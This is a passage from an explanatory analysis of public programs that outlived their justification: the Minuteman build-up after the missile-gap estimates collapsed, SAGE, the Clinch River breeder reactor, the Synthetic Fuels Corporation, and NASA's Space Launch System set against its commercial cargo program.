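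### Who disputed the numbers

The agencies' estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 differed widely. The August 1960 figures below come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and most of the others come from Bird and Bird.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the majority range |
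| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each service's view suited its budget. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would own, while a small Soviet force would leave more money for the Army and Navy. But the Army also had a good argument. In a dissent to the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the Army's intelligence chief wrote that the failure to find launch sites was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to overestimates.

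Budget interests cannot explain the whole error, because the CIA did not buy missiles and its forecasts were nearly as bad as the Air Force's. British analysts produced more accurate ICBM estimates from much the same raw intelligence, which suggests that American assumptions about Soviet intentions caused much of the error.

Interested parties spread alarm about a missile gap. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, got much of his information from Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. In August 1958 Lanphier told the director of the CIA that the Soviet Union had tested far more than the six ICBMs the agency had counted. Investigators found nothing to support this. Lanphier replied that six tests could not lead to 500 missiles in three or four years, so one of the CIA's figures had to be wrong. He was right that one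 was wrong, but it was the forecast of 500 missiles.

### What the satellites showed

A U-2 might have settled the question in May 1960, but the Soviet Union shot it down before it reached two suspected launch sites. That August, the first successful Corona spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. Proving that missiles were absent took longer than finding one would have, because analysts had to search nearly every place where missiles might be. Meanwhile, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing.

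On September 21, 1961, the agencies issued a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. It explained that the first Soviet ICBM was probably too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Moscow had chosen to wait for a better one. The Soviet Union had instead built 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The agencies now expected it to have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented and predicted 250.

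The actual missile gap favored the United States, which had 42 ICBMs and 80 submarine missiles by mid-1961. Those figures come from Robert McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which reached the White House a few days after the new estimate and set out how many more missiles to buy.

### How 1,000 became the number

The Minuteman was a solid-fuel missile that the Air Force could keep ready in scattered underground silos. The service had planned it before the satellites and Kennedy's presidency. The Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958) projected that it would begin replacing the expensive Atlas and Titan missiles in 1963, and cited a government committee's call for 600 ICBMs of all types. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, doubled Minuteman production capacity soon after taking office. By November 1961 the Air Force had 600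 Minutemen on order.

McNamara recommended 900 Minuteman missiles in silos by mid-1967 and 1,000 a year later, along with 100 on railway cars. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 on railway cars by mid-1967. For the next budget year, McNamara proposed 100 more silo missiles, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed 300 and the Air Force 600.

McNamara had sent the services a draft in late August, before the new estimate. The version that went to Kennedy still credited the Soviet Union with 25 to 50 launchers. In his *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961), Air Force chief of staff Curtis LeMay complained that McNamara was using estimates that were about to change significantly. LeMay nevertheless wanted more missiles, partly so that the United States could strike first if it had clear warning of an attack. He expected Congress and the public to support a bigger budget.

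Kennedy's advisers drew the opposite conclusion from the new intelligence. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* said that most of them thought McNamara's planned forces exceeded "requirements that can be justified on purely military grounds", particularly in light of the latest estimates. It also warned that even McNamara's plan might be hard to sell to a public that had come to expect ever more missiles. The State Department lists the paper under that title, but the text refers to Taylor in the third person and someone else probably wrote it.

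The administration canceled the railway version that December, but the silo program kept growing. Congress was also pressing for more weapons. In his statement *McNamara RS 70* (March 1962), McNamara had to defend his plans to a committee that wanted a new bomber. The 1964 budget approved 950 Minutemen, and the Pentagon was considering 1,200. In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* (1963), Smith, a White House aide, reported his colleague Carl Kaysen's view that 950 could do almost the same job as 1,200.

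Five days later McNamara rejected the Budget Bureau's proposal for a smaller force, according to Keeny's *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963*. The bureau's director, Gordon, then took the matter to President Johnson. In his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), he called the need for any missiles beyond the 950 "questionable" and proposed changes that would save $571 million in the next budget. By November 1965 McNamara's draft plan, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, referred to 1,000 missiles as the level already approved.

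### Did the Minuteman need a gap?

Minuteman's defenders can argue that it was a good purchase whatever the Soviet Union had. It was by far the cheapest ICBM. Each missile cost about $5.5 million to buy and run for five years, a quarter as much as a Titan II. The Air Force could have 250 Minutemen for the price of one wing of B-52 bombers with their tankers and missiles. Silos also protected the Minutemen, while bombers sat on open airfields. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had argued in 1959 that the United States should judge its force by how much of it would survive a surprise attack, not by comparing missile totals with the Soviet Union. McNamara's first budget review in early 1961, also in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, based deterrence on this ability to strike back.

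These are strong reasons to buy Minutemen instead of bombers or Titans, but they don't establish how many to buy. If anything, they support a smaller force, since a country needs fewer missiles when each is harder to destroy and the enemy has fewer to attack with.

The argument for a large number of missiles came from targeting doctrine. McNamara wanted enough weapons to survive a Soviet attack and then destroy bomber bases and missile sites, while keeping others in reserve to threaten cities. His target list for 1967 had between 1,350 and 2,200 entries, of which only 200 were urban or industrial. Future Soviet ICBM sites made up a third of the list at the low end and nearly three-fifths at the high end. Most of these sites were listed as hardened, though McNamara acknowledged having no evidence that the Soviet Union was hardening its missiles. The number of American missiles the doctrine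 called for therefore depended on a forecast of Soviet ones, even though the doctrine did not require a missile gap in 1961.

McNamara argued that the extra missiles the services wanted would add very little. This was true for cities, since in his middle case his force and the services' larger one would each destroy 79 percent of Soviet industrial floor space in 1967. But in his worst case, his force would destroy only 43 percent of the unprotected ICBM sites, and the larger force 97 percent. The calculations could therefore justify a wide range of totals, depending on the weight given to the worst case and to military targets. By 1963 the Pentagon was also counting the lives that extra missiles might save. Smith calculated that going from 950 to 1,400 missiles would cost about $62 per life saved, and doubted that anyone could use such a method to decide when to stop.

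The other defense was that the Soviet Union might build a large force later. McNamara expected it to have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964, which was a reasonable forecast. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), the intelligence agencies' October estimate, predicted 205 to 235 launchers for that date. But McNamara also wrote that the United States would detect any larger build-up in time to respond, because American factories would be able to produce more than 60 Minutemen a month and new ones would take about 26 months to deploy. That is a good reason to keep the factories ready, but it does little to justify building the missiles before they were needed. LeMay replied that delay would disrupt the program and raise its cost.

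By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. This may show that the hedge was wise, or that the American build-up provoked the Soviet one. Kennedy's advisers had raised the second possibility in November 1961, but said it was hard to analyze with any confidence. In March 1963 American intelligence agencies still saw no sign that Moscow was trying to match American numbers, according to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963).

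McNamara held the Air Force to well under half of the missiles it wanted, so the program was not locked in to the point of carrying on unchanged after the gap vanished. But military need alone is unlikely to explain the total of 1,000, because the president's own advisers thought fewer would do. Desmond Ball's history of the program, *Politics and Force Levels*, looks for political as well as military causes. Most likely, doctrine allowed a wide range of totals and politics pushed the choice upward within that range, though McNamara does not say so in any of the documents here.

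At the price McNamara gave, adding 400 missiles to the 600 already on order cost about $2.2 billion. If Kennedy's advisers were right, much of that money was wasted. No contract required the additional missiles, so any lock-in was political.

### SAGE

The Air Force's SAGE network (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was a defense against Soviet bombers that grew out of alarm over the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a system in which radar stations sent data over telephone lines to very large computers, which tracked aircraft and guided fighters toward them. The first center opened in New Jersey in 1958, and the network was essentially complete by the early 1960s. It ran until 1983. Estimates of its cost range from $8 billion to $12 billion in 1964 dollars, about the same as the cost of 950 Minuteman missiles in Smith's memo.

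SAGE could not stop missiles, and the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM before the first SAGE center opened. The system's computers were in concrete buildings above ground, so missiles could have destroyed them before the bombers arrived. Critics therefore consider SAGE to have been obsolete from the start.

The September 1961 estimate partly contradicts them, because it found that most of the Soviet ability to attack the United States still lay in bombers and submarines. McNamara counted about 150 Soviet heavy bombers and 1,000 medium ones. The heavy bombers were far fewer than the Air Force had once predicted, but the threat was still serious, and SAGE would have looked more useful in 1960 to anyone who knew how few ICBMs existed. The case for SAGE weakened during the 1960s as Soviet missiles multiplied. The Air Force cut back, canceling a plan for underground centers in 1960, and by Smith's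 figures planned spending on all continental defense fell by 18 percent between the 1962 and 1965 budgets.

### Do by-products count?

SAGE's best-known benefits were civilian. It brought magnetic-core memory, the standard computer memory until the 1970s, into large-scale production. It helped develop modems and interactive screens and trained many of the country's early programmers. IBM, which built the computers, used what it learned to develop Sabre, American Airlines' reservation system.

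These benefits matter to whether SAGE was worth starting, but much less to whether the Air Force should have finished it. Under the forward-looking rule, only future by-products can justify more spending, and many of SAGE's had already arrived. Core memory was working at MIT in 1953, and IBM and American Airlines agreed to build Sabre in 1959, when most of the centers had yet to open. The engineers would not have lost what they knew if the Air Force had stopped then. Defenders of SAGE also have to show that the by-products were worth more than what the same money would have produced elsewhere, including in civilian computing.

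By-products are a stronger reason to keep building when they depend on volume. A later version of Minuteman used integrated circuits in its guidance computer, which gave the young chip industry one of its first large customers. Each order helped manufacturers improve their methods and lower their prices, so canceling missiles would have slowed the industry's progress somewhat. But the government could have bought chips for other purposes instead.

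## Clinch River and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Forecasters in the 1970s misjudged America's fuel supplies about as badly as earlier forecasters had misjudged Soviet missiles, and the government started two large energy programs based on their predictions. The Clinch River breeder reactor, in Tennessee, was meant to get more energy from uranium. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation would help companies produce substitutes for oil and gas, mainly from coal and shale. The expected shortages never came. Congress kept funding Clinch River until 1983 and spent about $1.7 billion, but the reactor was never built. It created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 and abolished it less than six years later, with most of its money unspent.

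### A reactor for a uranium shortage

Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. A breeder reactor converts the common form, uranium-238, into plutonium, which can also be used as fuel. Supporters expected this to yield about 60 times as much energy from the same uranium. But breeders are expensive to build, and plutonium is costly and dangerous to handle, so breeders make economic sense only if uranium is scarce.

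Around 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's nuclear programs, forecast that the country would have 1,000 reactors by 2000 and would soon run out of affordable uranium. The actual number was 103, according to Sokolski (2019) in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*. Planners had also assumed electricity use would keep growing by 7 percent a year, as it had in the 1960s. By 1983 growth was below 3 percent, utilities were canceling reactors, and uranium mines were closing for lack of customers.

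President Nixon may not have cared much about the forecasts. His adviser David Freeman told Sokolski about a White House meeting shortly before Congress ended the supersonic airliner project. Nixon asked the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, whether the breeder would be another project like it. Seaborg said certainly not, and Nixon answered that they would go ahead anyway.

The economist Linda Cohen told Anne Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that by 1975 none of the assumptions behind the reactor still held. That date may be slightly early, since uranium prices were rising in the mid-1970s and seemed to confirm the expected shortage. In July 1975 Senator Edmund Muskie supported the breeder partly to fulfill the promise of "the billions of dollars already invested" in nuclear power (Congressional Record, 1975). The evidence was much clearer by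 1982, when GAO's *The Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor* described a "continual erosion" in the government's forecasts of nuclear growth.

### Always seven years away

In 1971 the government expected Clinch River to cost $400 million, and the electric utilities promised $257 million of that. The estimate was $699 million when Congress authorized the project, $2.2 billion in 1977, and $3.6 billion by the end of 1982. Consumer prices in 1983 were about two and a half times their 1971 level, so inflation explains only part of the ninefold increase.

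The utilities' share stayed at roughly $250 million. In 1977 the House voted 206 to 196 against making industry pay half of any overrun above $2.5 billion, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II* (1977). The amendment would have given the utilities a reason to press for cancellation as costs rose. Without it, they could support the project at no extra cost.

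Sokolski, then an aide to a senator who opposed the reactor, plotted the Energy Department's forecasts from 1971 to 1983. He found that completion was always about seven years and at least $2.1 billion away. The dollar figure can't be right for 1971, when the estimate for the whole project was $400 million, but it fits the later years. In 1983, after spending $1.7 billion, the government still needed another $2.5 billion, more than the 1977 estimate for the whole project.

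Unlike in the worked example, then, spending did not bring completion any closer. The remaining bill grew along with the sunk cost.

### Carter against Congress

President Carter proposed canceling Clinch River in April 1977. According to GAO (1979), his administration argued that the reactor would increase the risk of nuclear weapons spreading, that it was obsolete, small and expensive, and that the country had no urgent need for breeders. Congress refused to cancel the project. In November, Carter used his first veto on a bill that supported it, but Clinch River still received $150 million for 1978, as The Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics* reported.

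Neither side could win outright. Contractors kept designing the reactor and making parts for it, but no one built it. In his *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, preserved by The American Presidency Project, Carter complained that the government was "compelled to spend $15 million per month" on a reactor it did not need. At that rate, the project would have cost nearly $1.2 billion over the six and a half years between his proposal and the final vote.

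GAO disputed parts of Carter's case at the time. Its *Comments on the Administration's White Paper* (1979) said that his officials could have presented the facts in a more balanced way, and that different assumptions about uranium supplies and construction costs would change their conclusions. GAO also doubted that canceling one American reactor would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

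Even so, the episode complicates the lesson of the supersonic airliner. Clinch River also needed new money from Congress each year, and for four years the president wanted to end it, yet its supporters kept winning. The League of Conservation Voters' scorecards for 1975, 1977, 1981 and 1982 and the vote database Voteview show their majority shrinking.

| Vote | To keep funding | To cut or end it |
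|---|---|---|
| House, 1975 | 227 | 136 |
| House, September 1977 | 246 | 162 |
| House, July 1981 | 206 | 186 |
| Senate, November 1981 | 48 | 46 |
| Senate, December 1982 | 49 | 48 |
| Senate, October 1983 | 40 | 56 |

### The financing plan of 1983

President Reagan and the Senate majority leader, Howard Baker of Tennessee, supported Clinch River. But in December 1982 the House voted to remove its funding. The Senate restored the money by a single vote, and Congress told the Energy Department to look for more private investment. In May 1983 the House voted 388 to 1 to provide no more money unless industry paid a substantial share.

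The department responded with a plan for the government to pay $1.5 billion and private investors $1 billion. According to the Senate debate in the Congressional Record (1983), the utilities already owed $175 million of the private share. Another $675 million would be short-term loans, which the project would repay by selling $1.04 billion of federally guaranteed bonds. Investors would put in only $150 million of equity, and they would get generous tax breaks and a promise of their money back, plus interest, if the government never finished the reactor.

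The Congressional Budget Office calculated that equity investors would earn about 37 percent a year after tax, and that the plan would cost the government almost $250 million more than paying for everything directly. James McClure of Idaho, who led the project's defense, got the office's director to concede that the private plan would be cheaper under existing rules for pricing the reactor's electricity. The concession did not address the other complaint, that taxpayers would carry nearly all the risk.

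The plan would also have made the reactor much harder to cancel. Congress would have approved the whole $1.5 billion at once, giving up its yearly votes. The Energy Secretary could have signed contracts "incontestably", so a later government that stopped the project would have had to compensate the investors. The Wall Street Journal doubted that anyone could ever stop the project once construction began under these terms. Britain had put itself in a similar position with Concorde, though there the threat of damages came from another government.

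On October 26, 1983, the Senate rejected the plan by 56 to 40, ending Clinch River. According to Sokolski, the 16 deciding votes came from senators who had previously supported the reactor. He largely credits the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that had backed the project. Sokolski persuaded it to change sides, partly by pointing out that the reactor was in the home state of Baker, whom its staff disliked. Conservatives could then oppose the reactor as a waste of money without seeming to oppose nuclear power. Several other senators changed their minds, he writes, after hearing of an Energy Department film in which concrete exploded on contact with liquid sodium, the reactor's coolant. Sokolski was on the winning side and may exaggerate his part, but his account explains the sudden loss of support better than the uranium forecasts do, because those had failed years earlier.

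### Should Congress have finished it?

McClure told the Senate that manufacturers had already made more than 70 percent of the equipment and that abandoning the investment would be one of the most foolish choices it could make. The equipment did reduce the cost of finishing, but the $2.5 billion estimate of remaining costs already reflected that.

Clinch River was not worth $2.5 billion as a power station. The financing plan assumed income of $110 million a year for 30 years, which would have been worth about $1.4 billion when the plant opened, discounted at the Congressional Budget Office's rate of 6.75 percent. Even this was probably optimistic, because the plan priced the electricity at 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, while Senator Dale Bumpers cited a forecast that power in the region would be worth only 3 or 4 cents. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that was the obvious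 customer, did not want the electricity.

The case for Clinch River as research was better. In *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982), GAO doubted the department's revenue forecasts but advised Congress not to let costs and revenues dominate its decision, because this was a research project. McClure argued that each stage of development took a decade or more, so a country that waited until it needed breeders would get them too late. Senator Daniel Evans of Washington argued instead that burning fossil fuels would warm the climate and that the country needed alternatives.

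Evans's warning has held up much better than the uranium forecasts. But ordinary reactors don't burn fossil fuels either, so the warning was a reason to build breeders only if uranium ran short. Even the project's supporters did not expect commercial breeders before the twenty-first century, and by then engineers might have learned little from a 1970s design. The Energy Department planned to continue its other breeder research whatever happened to Clinch River. Stopping the project in 1983 was therefore probably right, though stopping in 1977 would have been better because it would have saved most of the money.

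### Contracts and votes

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen and the economist Roger Noll, with colleagues, compared Clinch River with other government attempts to create commercial technology. They wrote case histories of six programs: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. They set out how an efficient manager would run a research program and what politicians stood to gain from one, then used the case histories to examine how officials decided to continue, end or redirect each program.

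They judged that only the satellites' benefits justified their costs, though Cohen also considered the solar program a technical success. A research program pays for information, she told Michaud, and she called the other four failures because the government did not rearrange them after learning that their technologies probably would not work commercially, rather than because they sold poorly. This standard is close to the test for lock-in but stricter, since under it the airliner and synthetic fuels are failures even though Congress ended both.

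Cohen and Noll argue that small research projects are easy to cut because few people outside the laboratory notice. A large demonstration plant brings construction jobs and contracts, so managers who want stable funding have a reason to build one early. Clinch River had subcontractors "all over the country", as Cohen put it, and members of Congress could treat it like a dam or a highway. When its costs rose, the government cut smaller breeder research projects to pay for it, and the country lost some of the knowledge that was supposed to justify the program. Cohen wanted Congress to budget for science separately from technology development, so that overruns on a big plant would not take money from research.

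The 1983 debate included an unusually open example of trading contracts for votes. Representative Mervyn Dymally of California wanted the Energy Department to reserve $150 million of Clinch River work for minority-owned firms, and the department offered $100 million. Dymally's aide said the sum should at least be large enough to make "a viable lobbying tool". Sokolski writes that a majority of House members had received public works for their districts in exchange for supporting the reactor, but he gives no figures.

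Local interests also help to explain who defended the project. Besides Baker, its main advocates in the October debate were McClure and Evans, whose states had the government's existing breeder test reactors. But the contracts had not disappeared between December 1982, when Clinch River survived by one vote, and October 1983, when it lost by 16. They could protect the project while the vote was close, but they could not hold senators who had come to see it as an embarrassment. (Noll was not a neutral observer of this. He had signed a letter against the financing plan, along with the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and James Tobin.)

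### Two million barrels a day

Oil prices more than doubled after the Iranian revolution of 1979, and many people in Washington believed the world was running out of oil. President Carter proposed an $88 billion corporation to develop alternatives, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. Congress passed a version of his plan as the Energy Security Act in June 1980.

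The law set goals of 500,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. According to Resources for the Future's *Whither Synfuels*, the new Synthetic Fuels Corporation was to rely first on price guarantees, which paid a company the difference if the market price fell below an agreed level, and then on purchase agreements, loan guarantees and loans. It could build plants itself only as a last resort.

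Congress split the funding into two stages. It made about $20 billion available at the start, and over $5.5 billion of that went to a temporary program at the Energy Department. Congress would have to approve the other $68 billion separately, after the Corporation had presented a strategy. In February 1983 the Congressional Research Service (1983) reported that the Corporation had $14.9 billion available and that the Reagan administration did not intend to request more.

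The targets were unrealistic from the start. Within six months of the law's passage, the Christian Science Monitor's *Syn fuels* described them as unlikely to be met. The 1987 goal alone would have required ten plants producing 50,000 barrels a day each. Nobody had built a plant that size, and each would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, according to Resources for the Future's *The Death of Synfuels*.

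Then the price of imported crude fell from about $37 a barrel in 1981 to $27 in 1985, and companies canceled or postponed one project after another. Resources for the Future's *Synfuels* (1983) noted that at the start of 1983 they were building only two major plants, both begun with government help before the Corporation existed. By the time of GAO's 1984 review, *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*, the Corporation had signed contracts for two projects that would together produce 9,500 barrels a day, less than 2 percent of the 1987 goal. It hoped to commit up to $14.8 billion to about a dozen projects producing 132,000 barrels a day. At that cost per barrel of daily output, meeting the 1987 goal would have required some $56 billion in assistance.

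Reagan signed the law abolishing the Corporation in December 1985, and it closed the following April. Congress had canceled most of the Corporation's money before the Corporation could commit it. Resources for the Future argued that the government should have aimed to learn rather than to meet production targets, which distorted the whole effort. A few plants using different processes could have shown what synthetic fuel cost and how well each process worked, which would have been useful even with cheap oil. Abolishing the Corporation saved a lot of money, but a smaller program aimed at learning might have been better than either abolishing it or keeping it as it was.

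### The Great Plains plant

The Great Plains plant in North Dakota turns coal into gas. Subsidiaries of five energy companies built it as a partnership, with $493 million of their own money and about $1.54 billion in loans guaranteed by the Energy Department. According to GAO (1985), they finished it on schedule in December 1984 for less than expected. By then gas prices were falling, and the plant could not earn enough to repay its debts.

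The Synthetic Fuels Corporation proposed $720 million in price support to rescue the plant. According to a 1986 GAO account, the Energy Department rejected the package on July 30, 1985, because it would not keep the plant running in the long term at a reasonable cost to taxpayers. The partners defaulted two days later, leaving the government to repay the loan.

The roughly $2 billion building cost was sunk, so keeping the plant running made sense only if gas sales would cover coal, wages and repairs and bring in more than scrapping it. The Energy Department told the existing operator to continue, and the plant performed well for over three years. In October 1988 the department sold it to subsidiaries of Basin Electric, a power cooperative, according to GAO. The price was $85 million plus a share of future revenue, as reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. DOE, OTHERS AGREE TO SETTLE SYNGAS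 DISPUTE* (1994). The department valued the whole bid at almost $600 million, less than 40 percent of the loan.

Lippman (1990) reported in the Washington Post that by 1990 the plant was making money for its new owner, Basin Electric. Basin had to earn a return on $85 million, while the original partners had needed one on $2 billion. Whether the plant should run was a separate question from who took the loss, which the default and sale had settled.

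The profits do not prove that keeping the plant open was good for the country. Four pipeline companies had signed 25-year contracts to buy its gas and later disputed their obligation. If the contract price was above the market price, some of the plant's income was a subsidy from gas customers. There was also local pressure to keep the plant open, and a North Dakota task force had studied what would happen to the area if it closed. Still, running a finished plant is much easier to justify than building another one, and nobody built another.

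### Why Clinch River lasted longer

The difference in how long the two lasted is smaller when measured from the point when each rationale weakened. Clinch River continued for six to eight years after its forecasts failed. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation lasted about four years after oil prices began to fall.

Who was paying probably explains most of the remaining gap. The Corporation needed companies that would risk their own money, and many of them left when oil became cheaper. With few plants, the program had few workers, suppliers and towns to defend it. Clinch River's utilities had capped their contribution, so they had no such reason to leave, and its contractors were already at work in many states. The bad news for synthetic fuels was also harder to dispute, because anyone could look up the price of oil, while the case for breeders depended on how much uranium the country would need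 decades later.

Funding the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in two steps limited what the government could lose. If the Corporation had received all $88 billion at the start, it could have offered guarantees high enough to keep companies building even as oil got cheaper. But Congress had provided the first-stage money in advance, and the Corporation could have kept committing it without ever asking for the rest, so ending the program took a separate law. Falling oil prices, mismanagement and a president hostile to the program made that law easier to pass. Reagan signed it before the sharpest fall in oil prices, to about $14 a barrel in 1986.

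Clinch River faced more regular decisions than the Corporation did, since Congress voted on its funding year after year. For most of that time members voted only on whether to continue, and a majority always had some reason to say yes. The final round was different because Congress had specifically asked for a real private contribution, and the Energy Department did not secure one.

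## NASA's Space Launch System and its commercial cargo program

The Energy Department never found investors willing to take on a real share of Clinch River's risk. In 2006, when NASA wanted companies to carry supplies to the International Space Station, it made private funding a condition of payment. A year later, it dropped a company that could not raise enough. The program, Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), ran until 2013, paid companies about $716 million, and produced two rockets and two cargo spacecraft.

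While COTS was under way, NASA began the Space Launch System (SLS), a far larger rocket for sending astronauts to the Moon. NASA paid for SLS mostly by reimbursing the builders' costs, and had spent $23.8 billion on it by the end of 2022, the year the rocket first flew. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to phase SLS out, but Congress has kept it going.

### A rocket built from existing contracts

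SLS came out of Constellation, a plan to return to the Moon that began in 2006 and was canceled in 2010, just as the Space Shuttle was about to retire. Constellation and the Shuttle relied on many of the same suppliers. In the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2010*, Congress ordered NASA to develop a heavy rocket, which became SLS, and a crew capsule, now called Orion. The law, as it appears in the U.S. Code, required the agency to use "existing contracts, investments, workforce, industrial base, and capabilities" from the earlier programs as far as practicable. One stated reason for extending the old contracts was to limit what the government would owe for terminating them, so the cost of ending the earlier programs became an argument for the new one.

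Congress and NASA expected that reusing Shuttle parts would save time and money. NASA changed a 2006 contract to add a fifth segment to the Shuttle's four-segment boosters, and had another contractor adapt 16 leftover Shuttle engines. Combining old parts with new systems proved much harder than expected, according to the NASA inspector general's 2023 audit, *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts*.

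NASA extended existing contracts instead of holding a competition for the main parts of the rocket. By the time it was ordering later rockets, competition had become too expensive. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions* (2021) reported that a new contractor would have needed an estimated $4.5 billion to set up its own factories and methods for the rocket's stages.

### How cost-plus contracts pay

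Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses a company's allowable costs and adds a fee. NASA approves the designs, manages the schedule and bears most of the risk. Under a fixed-price contract, the company receives an agreed sum and absorbs any overrun, unless the government changes what it wants. Suppose a rocket that both sides expected to cost 100 ends up costing 160. The government pays 170 under a cost-plus contract with an agreed fee of 10, but only 110 under a fixed-price contract for that amount, which leaves the company with a loss of 50.

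Cost-plus contracts make sense when nobody can estimate the cost of a new technology, because a company would either refuse a fixed price or demand a very high one. This reasoning applies poorly to SLS, since the argument for using Shuttle parts was that engineers already understood them.

NASA tried to restore some incentive to control costs through award fees, which depend on officials' ratings of the contractor's performance. For the boosters and engines, officials rated technical work, management, cost control and use of small businesses. The ratings were generous. Boeing, which builds the rocket's core stage, received 86 percent of its available award fees on average, a "very good" rating, despite running three years late and billions of dollars over budget. The engine contractor, Aerojet Rocketdyne, also earned a "very good" after finishing 5 of the 16 engines. NASA moved the other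 11 to a new contract, where Aerojet might earn fees on them again, and NASA OIG questioned $19.8 million that the agency had already paid.

Some of the fee rules weakened the incentive further, because a company that lost part of its fee in one period could win it back in the final evaluation. An earlier audit had warned that this encouraged everyone to overlook delays and overruns as long as the finished product worked.

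NASA also let companies start work before agreeing on a price. NASA and the contractor took 499 days to agree on terms for the follow-on booster contract, although the federal limit is 180. By then the contractor had been ordering materials for over a year, and NASA had less power to bargain.

### Delays and the cost of a launch

The 2010 act set the end of 2016 as the target for SLS to begin operating. In 2014 NASA committed to a first launch by November 2018, and in 2020 it moved the date to November 2021. The rocket first flew in November 2022, without a crew. NASA had expected its four booster and engine contracts to cost $7 billion over 14 years, but by the time of the launch they had grown to at least $13.1 billion over nearly 25 years, as Space.com reported in *NASA's Artemis moon rocket will cost $6 billion more than planned*.

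In 2021 the inspector general projected that each of the first four missions would cost $4.1 billion to build and launch. The SLS rocket accounted for $2.2 billion of that, the Orion capsule for about $1 billion, its European service module for $300 million, and ground facilities for $568 million. The estimate assumed roughly one launch a year. A 2023 update raised the total to at least $4.2 billion, according to Gizmodo.

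These figures leave out money already spent on development, which makes them more useful for deciding whether to continue. But they overstate what NASA could save by replacing only the rocket, because it would still need a capsule and a launch site. NASA could save at most $2.2 billion per mission plus some of the ground costs, minus the price of the new rocket and anything it has already paid for parts.

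NASA has tried to make SLS cheaper, with limited success. It projected savings of 30 percent on each new engine, but left out an estimated $2.3 billion in overhead and other costs. It also planned to put production and launch services under a single contractor. Scott, testifying for the inspector general's office, told a House committee that this plan relied on unrealistic assumptions and would probably miss its savings target.

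### Attempts to end SLS since 2025

SLS and Orion are the core of Artemis, NASA's program to return people to the Moon. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending both after Artemis III, then planned as the first landing, and buying commercial flights instead. By July, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had led a successful push for about $6.7 billion to keep the existing program funded (Fortune, 2026). The money was part of that summer's tax and spending law. It included $4.1 billion for SLS, in four yearly installments through 2029 (SpacePolicyOnline, *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report*).

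In January 2026 House and Senate negotiators rejected the proposed termination. Their agreement barred NASA from moving money away from SLS and Orion until a commercial alternative had proved able to match or exceed them. It also required any future competition for Artemis launches to include an option based on SLS.

The administration had more success in shrinking the program. The 2010 act had required a series of more powerful versions of SLS. In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that the agency would keep to a single version close to the first one and use an existing commercial upper stage instead of developing its own. This ended upgrades the law had called for, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base*. The Senate committee still cleared its bill a week later.

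SLS carried four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026, which strengthened the position of the rocket's supporters. The Planetary Society's *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* described Congress as resisting calls to hand all crewed deep-space flights to companies that had not yet shown they could fly them. In May the House Appropriations Committee approved $2.6 billion for SLS in 2027, including that year's installment from the 2025 law. It also tightened the condition for moving money to an alternative, which would have to be certified to carry people, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*.

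The administration has softened its position, proposing in its 2027 budget to replace SLS after Artemis V, two missions later than before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artemis* (2026). Fortune reported that the proposal set no firm deadline. The administration also requested $4.22 billion for the capsule, rocket and ground systems together, 15.5 percent more than in 2026, according to a House Science Committee document. As of mid-November 2026, NASA planned to test docking with the lunar landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land astronauts by 2028, using SLS to launch the crews. The use of SLS for later missions was still under debate.

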